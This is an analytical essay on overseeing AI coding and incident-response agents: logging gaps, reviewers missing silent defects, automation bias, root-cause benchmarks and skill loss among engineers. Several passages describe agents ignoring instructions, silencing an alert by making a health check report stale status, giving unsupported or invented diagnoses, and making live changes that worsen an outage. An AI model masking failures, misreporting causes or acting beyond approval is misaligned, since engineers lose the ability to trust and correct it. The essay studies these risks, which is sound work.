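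The finding that agents failed to follow logging requests 67 per cent of the time appears to rest on only 15 pull requests whose task description asked for a logging change. The agents made the requested change in five of them. With so small a sample, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 42 to 85 per cent. Another 36 pull requests came from projects whose standing instruction files asked for more logging, and the agents followed that instruction in only three. But a general rule such as "log all errors" does not apply to a change that introduces no new errors, and some agents may never have loaded the file. The agents also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

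People made 72.5 per cent of the later edits to log statements in agents' pull requests, and automated accounts made the rest. Ouatiti and colleagues call these edits repairs and describe the people as "silent janitors". Later commits revised the logging in 77.2 per cent of agents' pull requests that changed it, compared with 81.6 per cent of people's. In people's pull requests, humans made 99.5 per cent of the later edits. Agents' logging was therefore revised no more often than people's, although it may have needed more correction. The 72.5 per cent figure does show that agents had not taken over the work of revising log statements.

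Only about 2 per cent of pull requests received a review comment about logging, whether an agent or a person had written the code, and most of those comments came from bots. Ouatiti and colleagues conclude that teams should enforce logging with automatic checks instead of requests. *Be Conservative* (Yuan, Park and colleagues, 2012) presents a tool that inserts log statements into existing code, slowing the programs by only 1.4 per cent. A user study suggested that the added logs could cut the time to diagnose a failure by 60.7 per cent.

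### What it means when no alert comes

A low signal rate matters because it affects what an operator can conclude from a night without alerts. The following illustrative numbers use the 14 per cent from the best model's overall result, treat every fault signal as an alert, and assume no false alarms.

Suppose a team releases 10,000 changes and 5 per cent of them, or 500, are faulty. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of faults raises 475 alerts and misses 25 faulty releases. Those 25 and the 9,500 sound releases produce no alert, so the chance that a release without an alert is faulty is 25 in 9,525, or about 0.3 per cent. If the monitor catches only 14 per cent of faults, it raises 70 alerts and misses 430 faulty releases, so that chance is 430 in 9,930, or about 4.3 per cent.

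If a fault has probability *p* beforehand and the monitor catches a share *d* of faults, the probability of a fault when the monitor raises no alert is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*). When *d* is zero, as with the connection check that always returned "healthy", the lack of an alert doesn't change the probability.

This changes how much reason an engineer has to check manually when the monitor reports nothing. Suppose a check costs $5 and finding the fault now would save $3,000, as in the earlier example of the stock service. After silence from the better monitor, the check is worth about $8, hardly more than it costs. After silence from the weaker one, it is worth about $130, but the engineer sees the same empty screen in both cases.

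A long quiet period does not make up for a weak monitor when a fault goes unnoticed because the agent never wrote the necessary log statement. That statement will be missing every night, so 20 quiet nights provide no more evidence than one. If the monitor instead had an independent 14 per cent chance of catching the fault each night, the fault would have only about a 5 per cent chance of escaping notice for 20 nights, and three quiet weeks would be as informative as one quiet night with the better monitor.

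### How a good record can mislead

Hidden faults can also inflate a team's opinion of its coding agent. Suppose again that 5 in 100 releases carry a fault and that 14 per cent of faults show. The team sees, on average, 0.7 faults per 100 releases and infers that 99.3 per cent of releases are sound, when the true figure is 95 per cent. It has about an even chance of getting through 100 releases without seeing a fault. If every fault were visible, that chance would be under 1 per cent.

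More data does not correct the error, because it only makes the estimate of the rate of visible faults more precise. After 1,000 releases, the team's estimate of reliability will still be near 99.3 per cent, and the team will be more confident in it.

Software can appear more reliable while it gets worse, if its logging reveals a smaller share of its faults. Suppose a team's hand-written code has 5 faulty releases in 100 and its logging reveals half of them, so the team sees 2.5 per 100. The team then switches to an AI agent whose releases are faulty twice as often, 10 in 100, but whose logging reveals only 14 per cent of the faults, so the team sees 1.4 per 100. Visible faults have fallen by 44 per cent, and a manager comparing the two periods would conclude that the switch had worked, even though real faults have doubled.

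The operators' own checking also affects the record. Suppose engineers who compare figures by hand find 30 per cent of the faults that the logs don't show. If 5 releases in 100 are faulty, the logs reveal 0.7 and the engineers find another 1.3, so the apparent reliability is 98 per cent. If the engineers come to trust the agent and stop checking, they will find only the 0.7, and the apparent reliability will rise to 99.3 per cent. That rise will seem to justify their decision to check less. This goes a step beyond Parasuraman and Manzey's learned carelessness, because here checking less also makes some periods seem free of trouble.

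Complaints from customers, such as the woman who bought the lamp, limit how far this can go. They are most useful for faults customers can recognise. If a shop shows an item as sold out when there are forty in the warehouse, it loses sales, but the customers who leave have no reason to write in.

A team that knew its monitoring caught 14 per cent of faults could divide the 0.7 faults it saw by 0.14 to get the true number, 5. It can't learn that percentage from ordinary operation, because its records leave out the faults nobody noticed. To measure it, the team has to cause some faults itself and count how many its monitoring reports.

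## An experiment on programmers checking an agent's code

Before a faulty health check goes into service, somebody has to accept it, usually the programmer who asked a coding agent to write it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often programmers in that position notice that the code is wrong. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom said they check whether an agent's result seems to work without reading the code.

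### Six tasks with a coding agent

The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35, and most rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each did six short tasks, such as totalling members' bills or building a waiting list for a class. For each task, they read a brief and asked the agent for one function, which it wrote directly into the file. They could then read and edit the code, run it on examples and question the agent. They could finish a task only once the code passed hidden pre-merge checks, automatic tests that run before a change joins a project's main code. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

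In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it was wrong and failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it was wrong but passed, which the researchers call a silent defect. Each participant did two rounds of three tasks, one of each kind, and saw the results of the first round before starting the second. The order of the three kinds varied between participants. One attempt at a silent-defect task has no recorded outcome, which leaves 71 attempts.

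### A refund that the agent ignored

In the billing task, the function had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The silently defective version treated a refund as a cancellation. The fault might look like this:

```python
def member_totals(records):
    totals = {}
    for r in records:
        if r["status"] == "approved":
            totals[r["member"]] = totals.get(r["member"], 0) + r["amount"]
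        elif r["status"] in ("refunded", "cancelled"):
            continue
    return totals
```

The code correctly totals a member's approved charges of $40 and $25 as $65, and it passes the pre-merge checks. Rerunning the example from the brief, or asking the agent to check its own work, might not expose the fault. A test with a $40 charge and a $25 cancelled one covers a real requirement, but it doesn't expose the fault because the code handles cancellations correctly and returns $40.

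The fault appears when the participant enters a $40 charge and a $40 refund for the same member. The total should be zero, but the function returns 40. The participant still has to notice that 40 is wrong, give refunds their own branch that subtracts the amount, and rerun the example to confirm that the total is zero. Reading the code closely would also reveal the fault, since one line groups refunds with cancellations.

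### Which defects participants caught

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent, but the rate varied enormously from one defect to another:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 |
| Tags | Separates "HIIT" from "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 10.1 |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 |
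| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first-listed status, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 |
| Attendance | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 |
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 8.7 |

The conflicts defect was a single extra character. The code used `<=` instead of `<`, so it merged a class ending at 10:00 with one starting at 10:00. A different set of six defects could easily have produced an overall rate of 20 or 60 per cent.

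After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. For 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix (79 per cent), they answered 4 or 5. Their average confidence was about 4.2 when they had fixed the defect and 4.0 when they had not, so a team leader who asked how sure they were would have learned almost nothing about whether the defect remained.

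The programmers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. These averaged 4.1 for the defects they fixed and 3.5 for those they did not fix. Sixteen people fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other. Ten of them said they had checked more thoroughly for the one they fixed, and one said the opposite. They gave these ratings after the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

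Participants also spent longer on the defects they resolved, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for those they missed. Part of this difference is the time it takes to repair a defect and test the repair, so it doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the rest. The tasks that took longest also didn't have the highest success rates. Participants spent the least time on the billing task, where they did best, and over two minutes longer on the conflicts task, where nearly everyone failed.

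Programmers with more Python skill fixed more of their silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. The beginner and advanced figures are imprecise because those groups had only six and seven people, but even the advanced group failed to fix about two in five. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relationship with success, though a modest one could have gone unnoticed with only 36 people. The results are no evidence that people learn to check agents' work simply by using agents a lot.

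The success rate rose from 27.8 per cent in the first round to 51.4 per cent in the second. Everyone received feedback between the rounds, so the rise could be due to feedback, practice or both. The feedback may also have worked by making people suspicious. One participant, who had failed a task they thought had gone well, concluded there might be a trap in the questions and checked more carefully from then on. Programmers at work have less reason to expect a trap than participants who had just seen two faulty solutions in three tasks.

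### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, test code and logged actions to work out how far each attempt had got:

| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but without testing any particular requirement | 23 |
| Tested a particular requirement, but one the code met | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
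| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a targeted test | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

Participants rarely neglected checking altogether, and in 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the required checks. But in 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested a specific requirement. Some reran the supplied example, and others told the agent to check the code or handle edge cases. One had the agent write tests and then ran them. If an agent has misread the brief, it may misread it the same way when it writes the tests. The code and the tests will then agree because they share an error, as the autopilot and the receiver did on the *Royal Majesty*. A more successful participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, although the brief required the function to ignore case, and tested a mixed-case input.

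In five cases the participant had the wrong result on the screen and did not notice that it was wrong. Some participants in the life-support experiments made the same kind of error. They opened every reading they needed and still accepted a false diagnosis.

In the second round, participants were better at recognising the defect once they had produced the evidence, doing so in 19 of 20 cases, compared with 11 of 15 in the first round. They also aimed more of their tests at particular requirements, although that increase was small enough to be chance. They were no more likely to go beyond the required checks, which they did 92 per cent of the time in the first round and 91 per cent in the second. The boundaries between the stages depend on judgement. When a second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the data on how participants checked, the two researchers agreed 75 per cent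 of the time.

Faults in error handling are probably harder to catch than these. A programmer can expose the refund defect with one extra line of test data, but has to disconnect a database to expose the connection check that always returns "healthy".

### The task after a visible failure

When a silent defect directly followed a task that had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50 per cent). When one correct task came between the two, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1 per cent). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people check the agent's next piece of work more closely, and that a single success is enough to undo this. That would fit Parasuraman and Manzey's account of how attention shifts.

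The second figure comes from 11 attempts by six people. Even if those attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 41 per cent. The difference between the two groups only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), and the researchers call it suggestive. The published counts also disagree by one. In the overall comparison, participants fixed 40 per cent of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure in the same round, which is 14, but the counts for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18 per cent.

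The idea that vigilance wears off has another problem. Participants fixed 39 per cent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in their round. If a failure raises vigilance for a while, the success rate should rise above 39 per cent and then fall back to it. The rate rose to 50 per cent, which is well within chance, and then fell far below 39 per cent. If the true rate were 39 per cent, there would be about a 3.5 per cent chance of at most one success in 11 attempts, and about a 13 per cent chance of at most two. The low figure may therefore reflect those six people more than how vigilance fades. The 39 per cent isn't a clean baseline either, because half of those tasks came in the second round, after the first round's visible failure.

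### Automation bias or the difficulty of review

People also miss defects in code that other people wrote. The experiment cannot show how much of the 61 per cent miss rate for silent defects was due to the belief that an AI had written the code. That would have required a second group who received the same code and believed that a person had written it. If that group had also missed 61 per cent, the difficulty of the defects would explain the whole figure. If it had missed 40 per cent, the other 21 points would be due to the belief about the author. The range from 1 in 12 to 9 in 12, with the same agent throughout, shows that the difficulty of the defect mattered a great deal.

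The pre-merge checks are a second automated system, which makes the results harder to interpret. One participant ran the tests and the checks and reported that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Participants knew that the checks covered only the basics, so treating a pass as proof fits the definition of automation bias. But that bias is towards the checks rather than the agent, and it could arise just as well with a colleague's code.

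### Experiments that change the stated author

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, came closest to making the missing comparison. They asked 385 participants to review a code change and accept or reject a proposed revision to it. Some participants saw the revision labelled as a person's work and others as an AI's, and the researchers controlled whether it was correct. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, whether the code was simple or complex. With roughly 190 people per label, the experiment could at best reliably detect differences of about 14 percentage points or more, so a smaller bias in either direction remains possible.

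In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code, each with a randomly assigned note on whether its author had used AI. The note made no detectable difference to the engineers' ratings of the code or to the number of comments they left. Engineers did rate the same code higher when it supposedly came from a senior colleague, which shows that the method can detect a bias. But the AI note was part of the short message describing the change, and some engineers may have overlooked it. Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs, and Butler and colleagues counted comments without scoring how many of the bugs the engineers found.

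When a label did have an effect, it made people warier of AI. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60 per cent for the more complex parts. Their eyes moved across it in jumps of the same length, which suggests that they read it no more closely, although many said they had. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review, so some of the extra time may have been spent comparing the code with it.

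In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four security flaws. Language models had written all the fixes, but after each choice the researchers told participants that a person had written one of the two. Some participants switched to that fix, but most ignored the claim.

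Practitioners also say they are wary. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, in which 64.9 per cent said they initially trusted AI-authored changes less than people's, and 61.1 per cent said they required more evidence before approving AI-authored changes. Khojah and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely entirely on such answers.

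None of these experiments found that people accept more wrong code because they believe an AI wrote it, so simple deference to the AI as an author probably does not explain most of the 43 failures in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Complacency remains possible, because in the 1993 flight simulation it came from working alongside software that performed consistently and did not depend on a label. The reviewers in the labelling experiments had not requested the code and had no history with its supposed author, whereas Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had requested it and watched the agent deliver it. To measure the effect of delegation, an experiment would have to compare people who delegated a function to an agent with people who wrote it themselves or got it from a colleague they had worked with for weeks.

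### Passing the tests without understanding the code

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis (2026) suggests why delegation might matter even if the label does not. He argues that a programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, because otherwise the change will probably fail. When an agent makes the change and it passes the automatic tests, she no longer has to understand the code. She has to judge how well she understands it, and people are poor at this. Spinellis cites research in which people overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers.

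To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a programmer understands the relevant code half the time. When she writes the change by hand, it passes the tests 90 per cent of the time if she understands the code and 10 per cent if she does not. A pass then raises the chance that she understands the code from 50 to 90 per cent. If an agent writes the change and it passes 90 per cent of the time whether or not she understands the code, a pass leaves the chance at 50 per cent.

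Even before coding agents, programmers could pass the tests without understanding the code, which is why the figure is 10 per cent and not zero. Reviewers have never had to prove that they understood a colleague's change, but the colleague usually had to understand the code to write it. When an agent writes the change, there may be nobody on the team who understands it.

Dissanayake and colleagues' results support Spinellis's point about self-judgement. The less skilled participants fixed fewer defects but were not correspondingly less confident, and one of them accepted code without fully understanding it because the tests passed. Spinellis also argues that an AI's mistakes are harder to spot than a person's, since language models produce code that looks plausible even when it is wrong. The experiment can't test that claim, because the researchers designed the defects.

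Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, offer more direct evidence on understanding. They watched 14 developers in Bangladesh build a small web application with their own AI tools, and midway through asked each one to explain, fix or change part of it. Three developers who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file. Three others could not find the relevant code in the application they were building. Two more had typed almost none of their code but were as quick as those who had written theirs, because their teams' standing instructions had made the agent follow a structure they already knew. Developers can therefore come to understand code by typing it themselves or by having the agent follow conventions they already know.

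The same researchers surveyed 116 developers. All but one (99.1 per cent) had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 93.1 per cent had used an AI's solution that they could not explain afterwards. Only a quarter read every line of the AI's code before running it. The survey had no question about accepting code with subtle bugs from colleagues, which most experienced developers have probably done too.

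The link with reading habits is more informative. Developers who said they read generated code more carefully also reported accepting buggy code less often (correlation −0.53). Each developer gave both answers, so some of the correlation could arise because some developers are more conscientious than others, or more eager to appear so. About half of the developers with at least eight years' experience read every line, compared with roughly one in nine of the rest.

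Latif and colleagues also recorded developers' reasons for accepting code, some of which had little to do with trust. One developer accepted output he doubted because he had already paid for it (AI companies charge by the amount of text a model processes) and expected to fix any bugs later. Another skimmed a change and merged it because the agent summarised it so confidently, saying, "The confident tone did the reviewing for me." Only the second case is automation bias. A reminder that agents make mistakes might have helped the second developer, but the first already suspected a mistake.

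## AI agents that investigate incidents, and the engineers who supervise them

When a service breaks, an AI agent may now investigate before any person does. *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026) describes tools that inspect alerts, search logs and metrics, compare the failure's timing with recent releases, and sometimes apply the fix. Sylvain Kalache once kept LinkedIn's systems running and now works for Rootly, which sells incident-management software. He likes the tools but worries that engineers are losing touch with the systems they are responsible for.

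### From the alert to the fix

Suppose the stock service has the corrected database check, so the firewall change at 02:10 raises an alert within minutes. An incident agent would then go through four steps:

| Step | What the agent does | What the engineer can check herself | What she sees only through the agent's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Receives "database check failed" | The alert and the rule behind it | Nothing yet |
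| Context | Gathers logs, metrics and recent changes | Any log or list of changes she opens | Which services, hours and search terms the agent tried |
| Cause | Tests explanations and ranks them | Whether the linked evidence exists and fits | Results that didn't fit, and explanations it dropped |
| Fix | Proposes reversing the firewall change, or reverses it | The proposed change, if it waits for her | The state of the system before an automatic fix |

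The second step saves responders work. Papapanagiotou (2025), in slides for a reliability engineering conference, complained that responders spend their time navigating between dashboards instead of reasoning. He wanted a tool to collect the service's owner, last release, recent configuration changes and most frequently failing requests within 30 seconds of an alert. Datadog, a monitoring company, describes its agent as gathering context, testing hypotheses and naming a root cause.

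An agent that waits for an alert inherits every gap in the monitoring, so it could not have helped with the original error handling.

The links in the agent's report are real evidence, but the agent chose them, and a few of the thousands of log lines from a single night will fit almost any explanation. Suppose the agent's diagnoses are right 70 per cent of the time, and it can find a supporting log line for 95 per cent of the right ones and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. Reading that line should raise the engineer's confidence only from 70 to about 73 per cent. She would learn more from a test that a wrong diagnosis would probably fail. If the agent blames a firewall change, for example, she could try connecting to the database from a machine that the change did not affect. If such a test succeeds for 95 per cent of right diagnoses and 10 per cent of wrong ones, a success should raise her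 confidence from 70 to about 96 per cent.

The agent's permissions determine how much an engineer can check before anything changes. In DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), podcast host Darin Pope describes increasing levels of automation. At the lowest level, software only alerts a person. At successively higher levels, it restarts or rolls back a service when it recognises a known pattern, suggests a probable cause, and proposes a code change for a person to approve. At the highest level, it fixes the fault alone, which Pope doubts will happen in the next few years.

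Nawaz Dhandala, who runs the monitoring company OneUptime, says he would now let an AI agent be on call, though he would not have done so six months earlier. In his setup, the agent investigates and writes a fix while the engineer sleeps, then wakes her to review it. But his 22 engineers ship half a million lines of code a week, more than 4,000 per engineer per working day, and read almost none of it. The engineer reviewing a fix at 03:00 has therefore probably never read the code it changes.

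Pope also worries that when a program crashes on a missing value, an agent may add a check for it without investigating why the value was missing. Such a fix can turn a visible failure into a silent one. In the stock service, an agent could clear the alert by making the database check return the last known status again, and an engineer who judged the repair by whether the alert had stopped would approve it.

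### How often agents find the cause

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests agents on records of failures in systems running on Kubernetes. The agent reads alerts, events and traces and has to name the components responsible. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, people wrote the 59 incidents and based them on real ones. In one, seven alerts reported high error rates caused by someone taking servers offline.

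When Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* came out in May 2026, every leading model scored below 50 per cent. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2 per cent, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5. The benchmark covers 59 incidents, so gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

Under the scoring described in ConfigDeck, an agent gets credit for an incident only if it finds every true cause, and it loses points for any wrong components on its list. A score of 56 per cent therefore does not mean that the agent was right in 56 incidents out of 100. It could have found all the causes in three-quarters of incidents, with a quarter of the components it listed each time being wrong. An engineer might find such a list quite useful.

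*Cloud-OpsBench* is larger, with 754 cases, and counts an answer as correct only if it names both the faulty component and the type of fault. The best of eleven models did so in 78 per cent of cases on one demonstration application and 68 per cent on the other, while the average across models was 59 and 49 per cent. The agents chose from lists of possible components and fault types, which would not be available in a real incident.

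For each case, the benchmark also specifies which facts an investigator must establish to justify the answer. In one case, payments fail because a database accepts only reads. The investigator must trace the failure from the payment service to the order service it depends on, and find the rejected writes in that service's logs. GPT-5, a 2025 model, gave the right answer without all the required evidence in 33.1 per cent of cases on the first application and 29.4 per cent on the second. An engineer can't confirm such an answer from the evidence supplied. If she approves it anyway and the fix works, she learns to accept incomplete evidence.

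This weakness may be easier to fix than accuracy. When the researchers kept the same model (GLM-5.1) but changed the software around it, accuracy stayed about level, while the share of fully supported diagnoses varied a lot.

Models did worse without access to the system, and their errors were easy to miss. When *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) asked them to infer causes from incident reports, they often made up plausible ones. In one case, file uploads had failed because of a configuration change in the load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers, but the model blamed a "backend service, API, or database". The automatic scoring still rated this answer highly, partly because it correctly repeated the symptom, so scores based on matching text can overstate a model's accuracy.

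In *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, similarly rates the company's model, from experience, as superhuman at reading logs and traces but still weak at telling causes from correlations. An agent would make this mistake if it blamed a late warehouse file for the wrong stock figures only because the two occurred together.

Both sets of benchmark scores show that an engineer who accepts every diagnosis from an agent will regularly act on a wrong one. But the scores compare models with one another, and engineers misdiagnose incidents too, so the scores do not show that a team would do better without an agent.

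### Bainbridge's argument

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about the people who supervise automated systems. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Automation takes over the routine work.
2. People remain responsible for the new and abnormal situations that the automation cannot handle.
3. To handle those situations, people need skills and a working knowledge of the system, which they acquire and maintain through practice.
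4. The routine work was most of that practice.

Operators of an automated system therefore need more skill and training than their predecessors, but their daily work gives them less of both. Bainbridge also worried that this problem would be hidden at first. In a passage quoted in a talk on InfoQ, a news site for software developers, she noted that former manual operators were supervising the automated systems of her day, which were "riding on their skills", and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills.

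Kalache applies the argument to on-call engineers. He writes that responders safely learn how their systems behave and fail by handling routine incidents, so an engineer whose agent handles those incidents will have less practice when a hard one occurs. InfoQ (2026) reports that Uptime Labs, which runs incident simulations, is concerned that responders who join only after an agent has been working on the problem will have missed the context.

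Great Circle (2026) distinguishes skill from recent knowledge. An engineer who worked on a service last week may notice a change that a very skilled engineer who hasn't touched it for six months might miss. Even PagerDuty, which sells on-call software, concedes that engineers will lose the "easy" repetitions that teach them to resolve incidents.

The first premise already describes some teams, and the second follows from how those teams assign responsibility. The fourth is almost arithmetic, since an engineer whose agent closes eight of every ten incidents works on only the other two. The third is the one that needs evidence, and for on-call work it rests mainly on practitioners' experience.

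### A forecast that ordinary statistics would hide

Kalache predicts that the average time to resolve an incident will fall while complex incidents take much longer. Both can happen together. Suppose a team has 90 routine incidents a year that take half an hour each and 10 hard ones that take four hours each, for an average of 51 minutes. An agent cuts the routine ones to five minutes each, but the engineers are out of practice and now need six hours for each hard one. The average still falls by about a fifth, to about 40 minutes, so a manager who looks only at the average sees an improvement.

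A team that tested the forecast could also mistakenly conclude that its engineers had lost skill. Before the team adopted the agent, its engineers spent an average of 51 minutes on each incident. If the agent now handles all the routine ones, that average rises to four hours even if nobody has lost any skill, because only the hard incidents are left. To detect a loss of skill, the team would have to compare the same kind of hard incident before and after, which is difficult with ten a year, all different. Kalache offers no data for his forecast, and his employer, Rootly, has an interest in it because it has worked with Uptime Labs on simulations for practising incident response.

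### Replies from practitioners

Boris Tane makes the most direct opposing argument in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026). He argues that agents have transformed how engineers build software, but the on-call rotation has not changed at all. He wants agents to respond first and page a person only for something truly new, "with the evidence already assembled". He has founded a company based on this idea.

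Tane accepts that people will get the hard cases, but assumes that these cases will be few and that the agent will prepare them well. The second assumption is doubtful, because people get the cases the agent failed to solve, and the evidence it gathered on those cases didn't lead it to the answer. An engineer who starts from that evidence may well repeat the agent's mistake.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Lorin Hochstein (2026) doubts that the agent will page anyone in time. He expects agents to fix many incidents, but fears a complex one in which an agent keeps trying remedies and makes the problem worse. The engineers who finally step in would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done since, and they might have to counteract the agent while it is still making changes. Hochstein predicts such an incident but does not report one.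 More practice would help only partly, because the agent's changes would be new to everyone. Limiting what the agent may do without approval would address the problem more directly.

Benchmark results suggest that, for now, people can find some causes that the leading agents can't, since the agents still miss causes that people had identified when they wrote the test. People can also do things that an agent often can't, such as ringing the database supplier or remembering that a colleague moved some servers. One could object to Bainbridge that practice is wasted because any incident that defeats a strong agent would defeat people too, however much they had practised. This objection will become stronger if agents improve and receive more of the information that people have.

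Unlike pilots, who do not build their aircraft, on-call engineers also have usually written and changed the software they look after, so they kept practising between incidents. A team like Dhandala's, which reads almost none of its own code, has given up much of that advantage. It has automated both the building and the repair, so its engineers no longer learn how the system works by doing either.

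### A trial of learning with and without AI

A randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, offers some evidence for the third premise. It tested whether programmers learn less about a new tool when an AI helps them use it. The tool was Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All 52 participants had more than a year's experience with Python but none with Trio.

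After a warm-up task without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that kept printing while other functions ran. The second was to write a function that retrieved records and handled errors when records were missing. Half the participants had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

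The participants with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 per cent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27 (p = 0.010), or about 15 percentage points rather than 17, which is still substantial. The AI group was not significantly faster, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second.

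The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the people without AI became better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them. Their explanation is Bainbridge's third premise on a small scale. But the ranking is uncertain, because Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison and splitting 14 questions by type leaves only a few of each.

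How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
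| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it debug or check the code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people in the first three groups averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the participants without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33 per cent. The lowest scores came from people who repeatedly asked the assistant to find their errors, a task close to what an incident agent does for an engineer. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the randomisation supports the overall gap but not the differences between these groups. Some may have asked for more debugging help because they were already struggling with Trio. The groups are also tiny.

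The trial studied people learning a new skill, so it is most relevant to a new engineer who joins a team where an agent already handles the incidents. It lasted about an hour, tested people immediately afterwards, and used a chat assistant that was already old in 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than the chat assistant did, because people don't have to think about what to ask them, but they did not test this. SigNoz, a monitoring company, asks whether AI is making working reliability engineers less capable without anyone noticing until the next unfamiliar outage. An engineer who has handled outages for ten years may keep her skills for a long time, but the trial did not measure how long skills last.

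### What the outage surveys measured

In October 2026 several outlets reported that AI-written code was causing outages. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, covered a July and August survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. Of these, 81 per cent said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months, and 93 per cent said an AI hallucination had led someone to misdiagnose the cause of a problem.

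The article names Undo, a debugging company, as the survey's client. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) adds that the research firm Coleman Parkes conducted the survey and that Undo works on AI-powered root-cause analysis. Undo therefore sells a remedy for the problem the survey describes, which may have influenced the choice of questions but doesn't make the answers false.

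The larger problem is that "at least one incident" is a poor measure of risk. Suppose AI tools contribute to 30 per cent of a company's changes, and those changes are as safe as the others. If the company has five incidents in six months, the chance that at least one involves an AI-assisted change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. The survey's 81 per cent is therefore about what one would expect if AI made no difference, but it is also compatible with AI making things much worse. Measuring the effect of AI would require the number of incidents per thousand changes, with and without AI, for similar kinds of change.

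The misdiagnosis figure has the same problem, and the leaders recalled cases instead of counting them from records. An incorrect diagnosis that a colleague spotted within a minute would count as much as one that prolonged an outage by a day. Still, the survey is reasonable evidence that wrong AI diagnoses are a common experience in large companies. Respondents also estimated that 35 per cent of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it. Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026), which draws on 200 leaders in reliability and operations, also reports serious incidents from AI-suggested changes, but Lightrun is another vendor of debugging tools.

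### Incidents that companies have described

Individual incidents could show more than surveys if a company published what its engineers saw and did. The closest example is Amazon, whose shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week of March 2026, including a six-hour failure that locked customers out of the checkout. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting that followed. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody removed the reference before the meeting.

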